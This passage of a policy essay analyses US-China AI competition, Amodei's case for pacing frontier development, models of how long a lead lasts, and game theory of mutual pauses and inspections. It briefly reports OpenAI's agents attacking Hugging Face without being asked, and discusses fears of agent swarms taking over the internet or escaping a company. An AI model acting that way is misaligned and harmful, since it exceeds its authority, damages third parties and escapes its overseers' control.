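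Poor test results do not show that a developer dropped safety work to move faster. DeepSeek may never have planned the missing work, or it may have lacked the staff and chips to do it. There is no good public evidence that a Chinese developer cancelled a particular safety test to catch up with an American company.

### Whether economic structure explains the pattern

Low margins could make safeguards harder for Chinese developers to afford. The table uses Rhodium Group's estimates of gross margins to show a hypothetical case in which monitoring adds 20% to every developer's cost of serving customers. The 20% figure comes from an OpenAI estimate that covers internal training and testing, so the table only illustrates how the same percentage affects different businesses.

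| | Gross margin now | Margin after monitoring | Share of gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65% | 58% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | 45% | 34% | 24% |
| Z.ai | 26% | 11% | 57% |
| MiniMax | 18% | 2% | 91% |

Anthropic could easily afford this safety spending, but it would take nearly all of MiniMax's research money. A Chinese developer could pass the cost on to customers only if its competitors did the same. The pressure not to raise prices would come mainly from other Chinese companies in the price war, so it would exist even without American rivals.

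When other companies run an open model, its developer has no way to monitor it and does not pay for monitoring. A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model can add a filter or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone use it. Developers of open models therefore have more reason to test thoroughly before release, but less chance of earning back the cost of testing.

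Chatbots in China need state approval, and every company must meet the same content rules to get it, so none loses domestic customers by complying. Competition should therefore do little damage to the safeguards that officials check, and more to those they ignore. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, but inexperience with jailbreaks could also explain them. Comparing Chinese models with American open-weight models of the same age and size would help separate the effect of China's economy from the effect of publishing the weights.

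In the United States, the events of 2026 offer little clear evidence that investors pressured companies to release models sooner. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came one day before Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Releasing the model might have impressed them, but OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait if it expected another embarrassing incident. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after it listed on the stock market. It had already raised its $91 billion by then, so it is not yet known whether its new shareholders will tolerate a longer delay.

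## Whether a lead would let the United States slow down

American companies have so far delayed their models by weeks. The fifth premise is that they could not delay them much longer alone, because China would carry on and overtake them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts a version of this premise but still wants the industry to slow down, and he treats the American lead as the time available to do so.

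### Amodei's argument

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins by arguing that slowing down would make AI safer. Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. First, since about the summer of 2026, AI has been helping to build its own successors, and models could soon improve faster than anyone learns to control them. Second, in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because today's models show the problems that researchers need to study. In his view, a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show those problems.

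Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he concludes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He calls a global agreement on pace "unlikely". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and he proposes a law that would include a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely.

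Whether slowing down reduces danger depends on how companies use the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But some of the necessary work is fairly ordinary, such as monitoring every training run, which a company can start doing within months.

The United States could widen its lead by slowing China down, through chip controls or measures against distillation, or by speeding up its own development, but only slowing China down gives American companies more time. If American companies worked at double speed for three months, they would gain three months on China but also reach each level of capability sooner, so a three-month pause would only put them back on their original schedule. They could spend the pause studying a more capable model,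 which Amodei would count as a benefit, but they would have hurried to build it.

Before Amodei proposed pacing, Anthropic had argued that democracies must lead in AI and must not waste their advantage in compute. The company has a commercial interest in that lead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the competition for customers and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay. Keeping Chinese competitors far behind would help Anthropic's sales whether or not the company ever slowed down.

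### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and stops. If China advances at the previous American pace, it catches up in six months. If it advances at only 60% of that pace because it has less to copy, it takes 10 months (6 ÷ 0.6).

A country that slows down without stopping keeps its lead for longer. Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *v* and *f* be the speeds of the leader and the follower, as shares of the leader's former speed. The lead lasts

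*L* / (*f* − *v*) months,

or indefinitely if the follower is no faster than the leader. The table applies this to a six-month lead. The last column shows how much later the United States reaches its final level of capability than it would have at full speed.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China draws level | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
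| 0% | 60% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 60% | 60 months | 30 months |

Amodei's limit holds exactly if China keeps going at full speed, because the United States then gains six months of delay however it spreads the delay out. If China slows down too, a gentle American slowdown gains much more time than a halt. The 30-month figure is optimistic, though, because American companies working at half speed would give Chinese developers more to copy than companies that had stopped.

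Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the copying explicitly. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by closing a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. After the leader stops, copying brings the follower less and less as the gap shrinks, and only its own research can take it past the leader. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

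ln(1 + *u*) / δ months,

where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. If copying supplies 58%, the same lead lasts about nine months. A paused leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its raw lead, but the figure of 12 months is not a finding. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to see how much copying it would require.

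The leader can also stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's example is only 13% of the leader's full speed. The compute estimates suggest a higher figure. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, so a country with one-sixteenth of the compute would work at a quarter of the leader's speed if its researchers were equally good. American companies could then slow down by up to three-quarters without losing their lead, but the lead would shrink, leaving them less time to react if China sped up.

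ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without losing its lead. It argues that Chinese developers advance faster by following American ones. They distil American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have shown to work, and buy training data a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about twice as far behind without these benefits.

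The effect on the lead also depends on how American companies slow down. If they gave up half of their training compute, they would lose about three months of their lead, based on the earlier estimate that each doubling of the compute ratio adds 3.25 months. Holding finished models back for another six months might shorten the lead by almost nothing, because Chinese developers would go six months without new American models to learn from. But such a delay would not slow development inside the companies, which is where OpenAI's agents got out of control.

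American companies are also trying to prevent copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and detecting suspicious requests have cut the data lost to distillation by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around these defences. ChinaTalk expects copying to continue in programming, because a developer who runs Claude can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese laboratories can test that code and train on whatever works.

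### Whether any lead would feel large enough

People in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, that they would be more comfortable with pacing AI development if the United States were further ahead. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the fear of losing to China does not depend mainly on the measured gap, because when China looks weak at the frontier, people point to some other Chinese advantage.

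Some well-known researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, but most have stayed in the United States. DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and a US slowdown would not relieve China's chip shortage.

China's advantage in data is also doubtful. Apps such as WeChat keep their content closed to outside developers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Raw text matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate that post-training would grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is still young.

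Some people also fear that the United States might lose its only advantage in a slowdown if China is better at selling AI, releasing open-weight models or getting AI widely used. Qian replies that people exaggerate these Chinese strengths and that many of them do little for progress at the frontier. She is right about sales, where Chinese developers are far behind. China is strong in open-weight downloads and factory robots, but neither would let a Chinese company overtake the best American models during a slowdown of a few months.

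President Trump's remarks after his September summit with Xi Jinping support Qian's argument. He said the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", about twice most estimates. By Amodei's reasoning, such a lead would leave plenty of room to slow down. Trump concluded instead that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

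Wanting a larger lead can be reasonable, because estimates of the current gap range from two to ten months. If Chinese developers kept up their speed, a six-month American pause would leave the United States ahead if its lead were ten months, but behind if it were two. A government could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how small a lead it would accept and measuring the gap every few months. Without a set minimum, officials can always say it is too early to slow down.

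### If adoption matters more than the frontier

People who think adoption matters most should find a slowdown less alarming. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power by adopting a technology widely over decades, reaching the next frontier model six months later does little harm. American companies could use the time to adopt existing models. Safety rules might even speed up adoption. Wang and Bequelin argue in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos* that clear rules on liability and testing can do this by making users trust AI more.

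Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why the best model should matter more than manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances. One answer is that AI may soon speed up research so much that a lead in models becomes a lead in everything else. He then asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI that powerful. A lead would therefore be most valuable if AI became that powerful, which is also when hurrying would be most dangerous.

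### When restraint would suit both countries

The United States could slow down by more than its lead if China slowed down too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models when two states would each choose, out of self-interest, to pause work on superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states. The most important variable is *C*, the harm from losing control of AI, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

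A simplified version with invented odds shows why *C* matters. Suppose two equally capable states compete, and the loser gets nothing. If both race or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses *C*.

- If *C* is below about 2, each state does better by racing whatever the other does.
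- If *C* is between about 2 and 22, each does better by pausing if the other pauses, and by racing if the other races.
- If *C* is above about 22, each does better by pausing even if the other races.

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They find a fourth, Subversion, when one state is ahead. The leader fears a catastrophe and is confident enough to pause, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Amodei warns about this outcome. It becomes less likely if the follower also fears losing control, so persuading Beijing of the danger could matter as much as widening the lead.

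Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. American public opinion is weak evidence of how Trump or Xi would weigh a catastrophe against coming second. Their paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

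Even if both countries prefer a mutual pause, each may be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. Each therefore gains 1.5 from an agreement and another 0.7 from secretly breaking it. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own development, and both end up with 1.0.

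Inspections remove the temptation to cheat if they are likely enough to catch a cheater in time. At the start of the pause, when the follower would need 12 months to catch up, a 32% chance of discovery is enough, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. This is a low standard, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

The agreement becomes harder to enforce over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years, a cheating follower could catch up in 5.7 months, so inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner, at greater cost. In Gan's example, the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the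 two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, so the agreement would need to last 60 months.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but they indicate what negotiators should work on. Cheaper inspections would help, and limits on new chips should too, because growth in compute shortens the time to respond. Chip controls could also make an agreement easier to police. In Gan's example, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

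### What a pause would cost each economy

Gan counts the money that a country saves on development during a pause as a gain. This saving makes up 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from an agreement. A government whose economy depends on AI investment may see a pause as a cost. By Gan's formulas, an extra cost of only 0.25 to either country would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. Cheating would become relatively more attractive, and the country would gain less from paying for inspections.

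A slowdown would probably put the American economy at more risk than China's, because American share prices, and the household spending they support, depend heavily on AI companies. The damage need not be large, since under a limit on frontier development companies could still sell their existing models and build data centres to run them. The main loss would come from investors who had bought shares expecting faster progress. ChinaTalk adds that revenue lost by American laboratories would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

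During a mutual pause, Beijing could continue its AI Plus plan with existing models. Its main objection might be strategic, because a pause would preserve the American lead in capability. There is little direct evidence that economic dependence on AI has decided either government's position. Trump cited the American lead as his reason for refusing to slow down, and he might have refused even if AI stocks mattered less to the economy.

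### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not announced any limit on developing it. After the September summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump told reporters that he did not want to open American AI up to China while the United States was ahead.

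Chinese state media have been hostile to Amodei's version of pacing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times describing it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. Amodei invites this reaction by asking Washington to hold China back and then seek its cooperation. In his second essay, he praises the new incident channel and calls for "holding the line on export controls".

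Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US government announced its rule on renting chips abroad. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to address AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that Trump wanted wider cooperation in agriculture, energy and AI.

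According to China's official account, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that covers much more than AI. The White House had not published its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared, so early reports relied heavily on Beijing's version. It did not mention AI chips, although China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new rule. Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

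The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers. But it depends on each government choosing to report incidents, whereas a pause would need inspectors who could find what a government was hiding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, thought they might prefer to make progress on farm trade first, because it is much easier than AI or chips.
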